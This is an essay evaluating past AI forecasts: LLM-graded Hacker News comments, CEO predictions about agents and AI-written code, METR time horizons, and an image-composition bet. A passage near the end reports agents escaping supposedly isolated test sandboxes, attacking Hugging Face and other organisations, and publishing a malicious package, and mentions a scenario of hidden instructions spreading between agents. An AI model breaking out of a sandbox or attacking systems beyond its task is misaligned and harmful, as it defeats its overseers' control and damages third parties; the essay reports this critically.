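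In effect, everyone starts with three extra grades of 3.07, about a B. If that is the average of all the grades, as it would be in IMDb's method, the model graded fairly generously.

### Reactions to the launch of OpenAI

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Karpathy's index for that day lists the discussion of the announcement with 1,107 points, 376 comments and an interest score of 10. Two other AI articles on the same front page drew another 238 comments. Someone collecting forecasts by hand would probably have kept a few lines from these 614 comments.

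The score of 10 partly reflects what OpenAI became. Using these scores to choose threads for study would bring hindsight back into the selection, whereas users' votes in 2015 determined the front page.

Grading the comments required an accurate account of what had happened to OpenAI, and the model's account was partly wrong. It described OpenAI as "a capped-profit entity", meaning a company that limits its investors' returns. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains that on 28 October 2025 OpenAI had announced its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The model could have looked this up, since it had a browser tool, according to the project's home page, *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025). It could have marked down a commenter who had correctly predicted that OpenAI would drop its limits on profit.

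The grading also involved a possible conflict of interest. An OpenAI model graded reactions to OpenAI for Karpathy, whom the press release copied in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, lists as a founding member. But the model's summary does not seem to favour the company, since it contrasted the original promise of an open non-profit with closed models and a massive corporate partner.

Many reactions to a launch are impossible to grade fairly, even with the right facts. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI turns 10 today. Where will it be in another decade?* (2025) quotes the researcher Sebastien Bubeck, who felt that he was "watching history in the making". Nobody would have counted this as a failed forecast if OpenAI had closed in 2018, even though it seems prescient now. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, which also gives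 a grader no forecast to check.

Elon Musk's doubts about the plan are harder to grade. In an email that OpenAI later published, he told Sam Altman three weeks before the launch that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI did become a for-profit company, with its non-profit foundation holding a 26% stake, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. A lenient grader could give Musk an A+, but he was recommending a structure rather than predicting what OpenAI would do. He thought the planned one would muddle people's incentives.

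A commenter who wrote in 2015 that a non-profit could never raise enough money to compete would deserve more credit, because that is a forecast with a reason, and OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. A grader who knows what happened could find a commenter who only called the plan naive equally wise, though that commenter would deserve no credit.

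### What the grades reward

*Hall of Fame* (Karpathy, 2025) gives the model's reason beside each grade. Some grades are for real forecasts, and others are for correct statements about things that were already true.

| Grade | What the model credited or noted | Was it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | The satellite company SES would be the first big customer for a reused rocket booster | Yes, and a specific one |
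| A | Machine learning would help to search for better model designs | Yes |
| A+ | The encryption standard AES will stay safe for decades | Yes, but only one decade has passed |
| A | In the Second World War, General LeMay stripped the gun turrets from his bombers | No, this is history |
| B | Automatically built layers of heuristics could not yet match people in 2015 | No, this describes 2015 |
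| C | The account had submitted the article, with "no visible prediction" | No |

The account ranked eighth has seven grades, for remarks on subjects such as sleep in old age, Linux version numbers and old Nintendo games. None of the reasons the model gave for these grades describes a forecast. The model apparently rewarded comments that match what well-informed people believe in 2025. It described one A+ comment about placebos as "aligned with current consensus". A commenter could earn such grades in 2015 by repeating what textbooks already said, which doesn't require foresight.

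The grades measure foresight poorly, even among the top ten accounts chosen for it. They are an even worse guide to forecasts about AI, because the leading accounts earned most of their grades on other topics, such as programming languages and computer security.

The language model also graded predictions that people had not made. One user wrote that Product Hunt, a site where start-ups launch products, felt like an echo chamber and that they preferred other communities. The model gave the comment a B−, partly because it "implicitly underestimates how long that model can persist", though the user had not mentioned how long the site would last. The model graded a guess about what the user thought as if the user had stated it, although some readers might also take dislike of a start-up as doubt about its future.

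Grades for similar content could differ sharply. One commenter got an F for suggesting two free suppliers of website security certificates that the industry later stopped trusting. The account ranked seventh recommended the same suppliers and got an A, with a remark that the model had "docked slightly" for it. That comment also analyzed other matters well, so the two grades may be consistent, but without fixed criteria nobody can tell how much the bad recommendation should have lowered the grade.

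Forum comments rarely include a probability or a deadline, so the model could not calculate Brier scores and had to judge whether ten years was long enough to test a prediction. Karpathy hopes that people can train themselves to predict better, but they can learn little from a letter grade on a vague remark.

The averages are also noisy, because seven of the top ten accounts have seven grades or fewer. The sixth-ranked account has two A+ grades and an A, which gives it a score of 3.63. Under the formula above, one more C would lower that to 3.40 and move the account out of the top 17. The same C would lower the leading account's score by only about 0.06, because that account has 25 grades. The three extra grades in the formula keep an account with one lucky comment off the top of the list, but three comments are still too few to establish a track record.

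Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results and found them "very interesting", but he didn't report having people check the grades. He compared the model's analysis only with his own mental notes on the first thread he tried, and thought the model's was better and much more detailed. He also noticed that the model graded too many comments that were good or bad only in a general sense, and that it recognised many usernames and seemed slightly biased by them. If so, well-known users' ranks may partly reflect their reputation.

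Some of the grading was good. In one thread, the model picked as most prescient a comment doubting that the smartwatch maker Pebble would be more successful in the long run than Oculus, which made virtual-reality headsets. Both companies had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Pebble shut down about a year after the comment, while Oculus became the basis of Meta's virtual-reality business. The forecast was clear and came true, but a collection made by hand would probably never have included it.

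### One writer's predictions in five categories

A later project also used a language model as the grader, but with stricter rules. For *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026), Kai Magnus, an AI assistant that the blogger Daniel Miessler built and runs, searched Miessler's archive of more than 3,000 posts for claims about AI. It rated each claim right, mostly right, still open, wrong, or not gradable. Many of the remarks that Karpathy's model graded would have fallen into the last category.

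Of 44 predictions, 9 were right, 13 were mostly right, 4 were wrong and 18 are still open. Another eight statements could not be graded. With half credit for "mostly right", the 26 settled predictions score 60%, close to the 57% the State of AI Report team gave itself on the same basis.

Fixed categories did not make the grading consistent. Miessler predicted in 2016 that people would carry portable reputation scores and that continuous streams of personal data would replace passwords. He gave no date for either, and neither is in general use, yet the first was graded as wrong and the second as still open. He also predicted that businesses would design services to be used by digital assistants rather than people. This was graded as mostly right, but a stricter grader would have left it open, since Magnus concedes that businesses still design for humans first.

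The post discloses the obvious bias of an assistant grading its owner, and says that when the assistant and owner disagreed, the stricter grade stood. But both had an interest in the result, and outsiders found the worst errors. Readers of the first version noticed that seven of its ten categories were ways of being right, and that some products it cited as evidence for 2016 predictions already existed that year, such as the dating app Tinder, which was then four years old.

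Neither project measured how often its model agreed with independent human graders, so neither gives a sound estimate of how reliably language models do this work. The readers' corrections do show that a fluent explanation and a plausible example are not enough reason to trust a grade.

### Extracting forecasts before grading them

A sound version would separate finding forecasts from checking them, which Karpathy's prompt combined. In the first pass, the model would read only the old discussion and copy out every forecast word for word, with its date, any deadline and any stated confidence. It would leave out history, advice and opinions. A second pass would then look up what happened. In this order, hindsight is less likely to turn a vague remark into a forecast.

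Leaving the outcome out of the prompt does not make the first pass fully blind, because a model trained on recent text has already learned what became of OpenAI. For discussions from the past few years, an older model whose training data end before the outcome could extract the forecasts. No capable model is old enough for discussions from 2015, so people would have to check that the extracted forecasts are really in the text. Replacing usernames with random labels would also help, though a model might still recognise a famous commenter's style.

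The criteria for grading each forecast, including how to treat one with no deadline, need to be fixed before anyone looks up the outcome. Several graders should then apply them separately. Using different models helps expose arbitrary verdicts, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

People should therefore grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. Raw agreement between the two can be misleading. Suppose the people and the model each mark 80 of the same 100 forecasts as correct. If the model had picked its 80 at random, the two would still agree on 68 forecasts on average, so agreement on 76 would be unimpressive. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

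Unlike a list of quotations, whole threads also record what other people thought at the time. If fifty commenters expected a product to fail and one expected it to succeed, the one deserves more credit for being right than any of the fifty would have. The comments are only a rough baseline, because commenters are not a random sample and those who agree with a popular comment may just vote for it. Grading against that baseline would still stop people from earning top marks for saying what everyone already believed.

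## Public statements about AI agents and what agents did

Most of the agent forecasts that people still argue about came from the heads of AI companies and a few well-known engineers. They made these forecasts in talks, blog posts and podcasts, so the wording and dates are easier to find than those of old forum posts. But many of these people sell agents, and few of them said what would prove their forecasts wrong.

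Enthusiasm for agents is older than these forecasts. In spring 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. It had OpenAI's GPT-4 model split a user's goal into steps, attempt each step with tools such as web search, and then prompt itself again with the results. The program often got stuck in loops, and few people got useful work out of it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who collects his blog's predictions on one page, wrote in January 2025 that agents had attracted "a huge amount of buzz" since soon after ChatGPT's launch. He thought their unreliability had kept them from taking off.

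### Promises for 2025

On 6 January 2025 Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post called "Reflections" that 2025 "may" bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Because he said "may", no outcome could have proved him wrong. The claim about output is more useful to check than the one about joining the workforce, since a company can adopt an agent without producing anything more or better.

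In a February post, Altman described a software agent that would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks "up to a couple of days long". It would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He gave no date, and he expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. He was more cautious about 2025 in this post than in his famous sentence from January.

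In Davos on 21 January 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said this would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," he said (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). Two days later OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that typed and clicked in a web browser. According to Axios' AI newsletter (2025), Operator offered only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries.

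Also in January, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", but warned that it would be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). At the end of April, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on agents within 12 to 18 months.

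Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code within* (2025) accused Zuckerberg of pushing his forecast back from 2025 to mid-2026 at the earliest. This seems a little unfair, because he made two different forecasts. In January he predicted an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. In April he predicted how much of a project's code AI would write, and he expected that code to be better than a very good engineer's on the team. The first forecast could have come true in December 2025 before the second did. Engadget's other complaint, that such forecasts are advertisements for products that don't exist yet, is harder to dismiss.

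Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific forecast at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", or by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months, by March 2026. He expected programmers to still specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He did not say whether "the code" meant code at Anthropic, at AI companies or everywhere, but he was answering a question about AI's effect on jobs in general, which suggests he meant everywhere.

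### Forecasts that agents would disappoint

Willison's forecast of 10 January 2025 was headed "Agents fail to happen, again". He complained that a dozen people would give a dozen definitions of an agent, so he chose one for his prediction, an assistant that acts semi-autonomously in the world for its user, as a travel agent does. He said he would be "very surprised" if any model released in the next twelve months were reliable enough for this. He worried even more about gullibility, since an agent with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains.

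He made exceptions for coding assistants, which write, run and fix code in a loop, and research assistants, which run many searches and write up what they find. He thought both already worked. The definition and these exceptions make his forecast much easier to grade than the heading alone.

In October 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy on Patel's podcast why he expected a decade of agents rather than a year of agents. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by thezvi, notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among those who used the "year" slogan. Karpathy used coding agents himself, but Coacci (2025) quotes him as calling agents "cognitively lacking" and saying it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues".

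The disagreement was partly about what "agent" means. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that Karpathy thought of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", which was not the definition Willison preferred. A day earlier, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents after all. Given their different definitions, the two could have watched the same program and disagreed about whether agents had arrived. Karpathy's forecast runs to about 2035, so it is too early to judge.

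### Did agents arrive in 2025?

A year after Altman's post, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, published *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* He accepted that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were very good, but argued that nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. In his main example, ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product, spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He also quoted Gary Marcus, who thinks agents built on language models will never deliver what companies promised.

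One failure on one website can't show how often agents fail. Newport also wrote, mistakenly, that coding agents had become good in "previous years". Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring, so 2025 did produce at least one kind of agent that many people used at work. A commenter under Newport's post called 2025 the year of coding agents, which seems about right. Another commenter stopped agreeing with Newport after seeing OpenClaw, a general assistant from November 2025 that can run on a small home computer, though this is only one person's impression.

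The case against Newport comes mostly from programmers. Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, described the models released at the end of 2025 as an "inflection point" that made much harder coding problems solvable. By then he was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand. He also quoted Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, where teams had been trying since the previous year to build a system for coordinating agents. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem and said it generated in an hour what the teams had built in that year.

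Dogan added that the result was a toy version and not perfect. She also knew exactly what to ask for, after her colleagues had argued over the options for a year. The hour therefore doesn't include much of the work, though getting that result in an hour is still impressive.

Willison attributes the success of coding agents to the fact that code can be checked automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can score huge numbers of programming attempts without human help by running tests on the code. An agent's choice of hotel is much harder to score. Willison's explanation fits the events of 2025 better than Marcus's view, since coding agents use the same kind of language model and did deliver much of what companies had promised. It is little help in predicting how fast agents will improve at work that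 nobody can test automatically.

Altman's forecast therefore looks mostly wrong for 2025. Software teams changed how they worked, but much of the strongest evidence of this dates from the last six weeks of the year, too late to change many companies' output. Altman wrote in June that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", which may be true but is an easier standard than the one he had set in January.

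Weil's forecast came true only in a weak sense. Two days after he spoke, OpenAI had a product that could act in the world, since Operator could attempt an online order. But he had also given filling out forms as an example, and agents still had trouble with drop-down menus, which are part of many forms. Even *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario known for its very fast timeline, had described that year's agents as unreliable.

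Willison (2026) was harder on himself than most forecasters are. On 5 January, he wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, "With hindsight I did very badly", but he didn't list his mistakes there. Some of his longer-range forecasts had been poor, including one that a film made with generative AI tools would win an Oscar within six years, when one already had. But for 2025 he had predicted that general assistants would disappoint while coding and research agents worked, which is close to what Newport described. He seems to have missed how much better the coding agents would get. By the standards of the collections discussed earlier, his agent forecast deserves to be rated at least partially correct.

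### How long a task agents could complete

METR's time horizons, introduced earlier, give a better idea of how fast agents improved than programmers' anecdotes can. Forecasting contests have also included questions about scores on coding and computer-use benchmarks, but time horizons measure something closer to what Altman and the others were claiming.

| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
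| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The dates are release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March and added to its chart in May. The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the horizon for Opus 4.5 may be closer to 256 minutes. Even so, the horizon roughly quadrupled between February and November 2025. By this measure, agents improved very quickly in 2025, but most of METR's tasks are in software, where Newport also thought agents were good.

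The recent measurements are less certain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last value in the table is only a lower bound. It also described its June 2026 figures as not robust. METR does not seem to have published horizons for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out in July and September. Agents have probably continued to improve since the spring, but the amount can no longer be determined from this measure.

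### Eight hours of work by mid-2026

*2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that by mid-2026 models would "be able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)". The forecast as quoted has no success rate, so whether he was right depends on which rate one chooses.

If he meant that a model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, his prediction came true several months before its deadline. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The 90% forecast from *AI and Its Consequences*, quoted earlier, set a very similar standard and also came true, so its Brier score is 0.01.

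If he meant success 80% of the time, he was wrong. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which has the longer 50% horizon of the two models, at about 3 hours, well under half of what the forecast requires.

One can use both horizons to estimate how often Mythos Preview would succeed at eight-hour tasks. METR's method assumes that the odds of success shrink by the same factor every time tasks double in length. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the calculation goes as follows:

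1. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 3 hours and 1 to 1 at 16 hours.
2. Going from 3 hours to 16 takes about 2.4 doublings, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.
3. Eight hours is one doubling short of 16, so the odds there are about 1.8 to 1.
4. Odds of 1.8 to 1 are a success rate of about 64%.

A longer 50% horizon would change the expected success rate very little. With a 20-hour horizon, the rate would be 66%. An employer who gave the model ten such tasks could expect six or seven good results, but would have to check all ten to find them.

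If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours. METR's figure was about 3 hours, so Mythos Preview failed at fairly short tasks more often than its record on long ones would suggest. The 50% horizon is therefore an especially optimistic guide to how long a task one can rely on the model to complete.

Even on the stricter standard, Schrittwieser may have been only a few months early. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If it kept growing at that rate from three hours in March, it would reach eight hours around September.

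The eight hours could also refer to the agent's own running time. That would make the forecast too easy to meet, because a program can run all day without producing anything useful.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast has a number and a deadline but doesn't specify whose code it covers. It was fairly accurate at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called it "largely true" there in January 2026, though it gave his deadline as six to nine months. Two days later, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, and said Claude wrote all of them.

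In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gave a lower figure, saying that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's products and systems in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Cherny may have been counting differently or speaking loosely. But if the later figure is more accurate and the share had been rising, Anthropic itself had probably not reached 90% by September 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool they describe and so benefits from high figures.

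Other companies were much further from Amodei's forecast. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code checked in there involved engineers accepting AI suggestions, up from about a quarter the previous autumn. That was a month after Amodei spoke, so Google would have had to nearly triple its share in five months to meet the forecast. Google's measure also differs from Anthropic's, because accepting a suggested line is not the same as giving an agent the whole task. Fortune put the share at most businesses other than Anthropic at about 20% to 40% in January 2026.

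| Whose code, and when | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, after a steep rise | Probably missed |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" in January according to Cherny, over 80% in May according to the company | Near 90%, but "essentially all" is doubtful |
| Most other businesses, January 2026 | About 20% to 40% | Missed by a wide margin |

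A few companies at the frontier can't do much to raise the overall share of code written by AI. If they produced 5% of the world's new code and AI wrote all of it, while AI wrote 30% of the code everywhere else, the overall share would be 33.5%. So on the broadest reading of Amodei's prediction, which fits the question he was answering, he was badly wrong about the date. When his six months were up, The Information ran a column about the missed deadline. He was right that the share would rise, since Fortune put it at basically zero three years earlier.

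Jessica Taylor marked Amodei's forecast false because she did not consider the number of lines a relevant measure. An engineer might write 100 difficult lines and have an agent add 900 lines of routine tests, and AI would then have written 90% of the code but much less than 90% of what mattered. Her objection is a good reason to be cautious about the percentages, but a less convincing reason to mark the forecast false, because Amodei was predicting only who would write the code and had said that programmers would keep the design work. The forecast was still wrong, however, according to the industry's figures.

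In January 2026 he made a bolder prediction. According to Fortune, he said in Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most of software engineering, which would be between July 2026 and January 2027. That includes some of the work he had said in 2025 would still be done by people.

### Agents inside companies

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how many companies use agents or benefit from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The figures are self-reported, and a company might be scaling agents in only one department. Still, they fit Altman's forecast badly, even allowing an extra eight months.

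Part of the delay may come from how companies are organized rather than from the models. Willison quotes Will Larson, who wrote about introducing AI at the company Imprint. Larson thinks adoption takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work. In a start-up, one person may provide all three, while a large company needs three departments to cooperate. If he is right, agents could be good enough for a job long before most large companies use them for it.

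Meta's experience suggests that enthusiasm and money don't guarantee fast progress on agents. When executives planned a reorganization in January and February 2026, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, and their best people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May, the company laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI. On 2 July, Zuckerberg told employees that for at least four months, agent development had not sped up "in the way that we expected". Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the meeting, based on a recording.

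He was explaining a reorganisation that had gone badly, which gave him a reason to blame the technology. But he had a much bigger reason to praise it, because Meta was expected to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year. His remark is also consistent with METR's measurements. He complained that progress had not sped up, not that it had stopped, and the big jump to Claude Opus 4.6 came in February, just before the four months he was describing.

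He expected larger benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. The deadline for his forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on agents is the end of October. His comments in July don't show whether that forecast is right, because agents could write most of the code and still disappoint him.

### Willison's forecasts for 2026

Willison made new predictions in January 2026, with more confidence in coding agents than before. He first predicted that within the year it would become "undeniable" that language models write good code, and he doubted that sceptics could keep denying it for even three months. This wording would fail the clairvoyant test described earlier, because people can deny almost any claim. If it means that most experienced programmers who use these tools accept their code as good, the prediction is probably right, though the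 evidence is mostly testimony from enthusiasts and companies that sell the tools.

Willison also predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full web browser mainly with AI. Later that month, one developer using a single agent produced a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code (Willison, 2026). It displayed Willison's blog almost perfectly, with one image missing. Progress was faster than he had expected, and he raised his forecast to a browser good enough for everyday use. The original forecast is still open because the developer's browser was only a basic one.

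Willison also predicted that "we're finally going to solve sandboxing" within a year. He wanted to run all other people's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can't reach the rest of the computer. He thought the technology existed but was too awkward to use. He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the space shuttle lost in 1986. He expected people to give agents wide access to their computers and become careless because nothing bad happened, until eventually something did. In the worst version he imagined, an attacker would hide instructions in text that agents read, and those instructions would spread from computer to computer through shared software.

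In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Willison described the July events as accidental cyberattacks.

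He was right that 2026 would bring a security failure serious enough to make headlines. He had made similar forecasts every six months and been wrong each time. He was less accurate about how it would happen. The agents were running in company tests rather than on careless programmers' computers, and nobody had tricked them with hidden instructions, as far as the published accounts show. By a strict standard, the forecast was only partly correct. The sandboxing forecast has until January 2027, but it already looks unlikely to come true, since OpenAI's agents escaped from another supposedly secure sandbox in September, as Fortune reported that month.

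## Bets and predictions about images, sound and video

Some of the people who disagreed about images and video bet money and agreed beforehand how to decide the winner, whereas company heads who set dates for agents risked little more than embarrassment. The best-known early forecast about images and video had no stakes and set no date. It was a blog post called "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away", which Andrej Karpathy published in October 2012, when he was a doctoral student.

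### Karpathy's photograph

The post is about a photograph of Barack Obama. As Eversberg (2024) recounts in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, Pete Souza took it in August 2010 at the University of Texas in Austin. Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in the volleyball locker room, and Obama had put a toe on the scale. To find this funny, Karpathy (2012) wrote in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, a viewer has to work out that:

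1. these are people in a hallway
2. some of them are reflections in three mirrors
3. one of them is Obama, though his face takes up only a few pixels
4. a man is standing on a scale, which the viewer infers partly from his pose because the scale hardly shows against the background
5. Obama's foot is just on top of the scale
6. a scale measures force, so it will read too high
7. the man can't see what Obama is doing and probably won't feel the slight push
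8. people are self-conscious about their weight, so the reading will confuse him
9. the people in the back are amused because they see this coming
10. a president is an unlikely person to do this, which makes it funnier

The photograph shows a locker room, so Karpathy got the first item slightly wrong, but he still understood the joke. Anyone who tested a machine with this photograph would have to decide whether to accept the same mistake.

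In 2012, the leading tests of computer vision required a program to choose one label for a whole image or draw boxes around the objects in it. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He doubted that a better learning algorithm and more images, video and text would be enough, and thought computers might also need bodies and years of experience acting in the world.

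"Really, really far away" can't be checked because it gives no date, but his ideas about method can be. The models that later explained jokes in pictures had no bodies and learned from a great deal of text and images, much as the people he disagreed with had expected. He was more accurate when he wrote that getting the right training data in the right form would be a central problem. *Flamingo* (Alayrac and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a DeepMind model of the same name, found that a vision network trained on pictures with fuller captions did better than one trained on about six times as many pictures with short, noisy captions.

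It is uncertain when a model first explained the Obama photograph. Flamingo, an early candidate, joined a vision network to a language model with 70 billion parameters. In selected examples, it conversed about several pictures and drew simple inferences from them. Azerbayev (2023) presented Karpathy's challenge alongside the model in a lecture titled *Flamingo*. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then introduced a model that accepted images as well as text. According to Roboflow's *Speculating on How GPT-4 Changes Computer Vision*, the report includes an example in which GPT-4 explains a visual joke, though not the one in the Obama photograph. Models could therefore explain at least some visual jokes about ten years after Karpathy's post.

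A model's correct explanation of the Obama photograph would now prove little, because Karpathy's post explaining it has been on the web since 2012. A model may also guess from the wording of the question. Alayrac and colleagues found that Flamingo sometimes gave answers that were plausible given the question but wrong for the picture. A better test would be to alter the photograph, for example by moving Obama's foot to the floor, and ask the model whether it was still funny.

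### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, which produced attractive pictures but often muddled complicated instructions. He expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning that it was as hard as building human-level AI, and he offered to bet.

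The disagreement was about composition, which here means relating the parts of a picture to each other as the description says. One of the prompts they chose was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". A generator must include the astronaut, the fox, the lipstick and space, and must also show the astronaut holding the fox and the fox wearing the lipstick. The best images of June 2022 usually had all the parts, but the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut, where it seemed more plausible. A program that ignored word order could not tell this prompt from one about a fox holding an astronaut who wears lipstick.

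Alexander (2025) gives the other four prompts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular" for at least three prompts. The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Because some generators refused to draw people, robots could take their place.

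The rule set a strict standard for each image but didn't require the generator to meet it consistently. If a generator drew each scene correctly one time in ten, and each try was independent, ten tries would give it a 65% chance of at least one correct image for any given prompt. It would then have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which was enough for Alexander to win.

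In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had won him the bet by passing the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Many readers disagreed, so Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked its staff to check. They accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot hardly looked like a farmer or appeared to be in a cathedral, and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

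| Date | Generator | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

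Surge AI graded the January 2024 images because a forecasting contest had asked whether any model would win the bet by the end of 2023. Users of prediction markets had put the chance at 62%, a forecast that gets a Brier score of 0.38. Some of these users were furious with the grader.

Imagen 3 images from December 2024 probably met the terms of Scott Alexander's image composition bet six months before the deadline. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* reported that the images failed only the raven prompt. Alexander, looking at Imagen 3 images from the same month, judged that they also failed the fox prompt because the fox had no lipstick. Either count was enough to win the bet, but no judge had ruled on it.

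GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try in June 2025, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. He counted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, though Surge AI had been stricter about an orange ball in 2022. The colour could not have changed the result, since Alexander needed only three prompts.

Alexander won the bet, but his original remark was wrong about timing. He had expected the problems to go away within months, but a generator took 30 to 36 months to pass three prompts. Someone collecting predictions who found only the remark would have counted it as another overestimate.

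### What Alexander's win did not settle

Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Gary Marcus objected to the word "master". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) conceded that Alexander had won the bet but argued that success on a few prompts does not amount to a general ability. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own picture when he asked it to find the errors.

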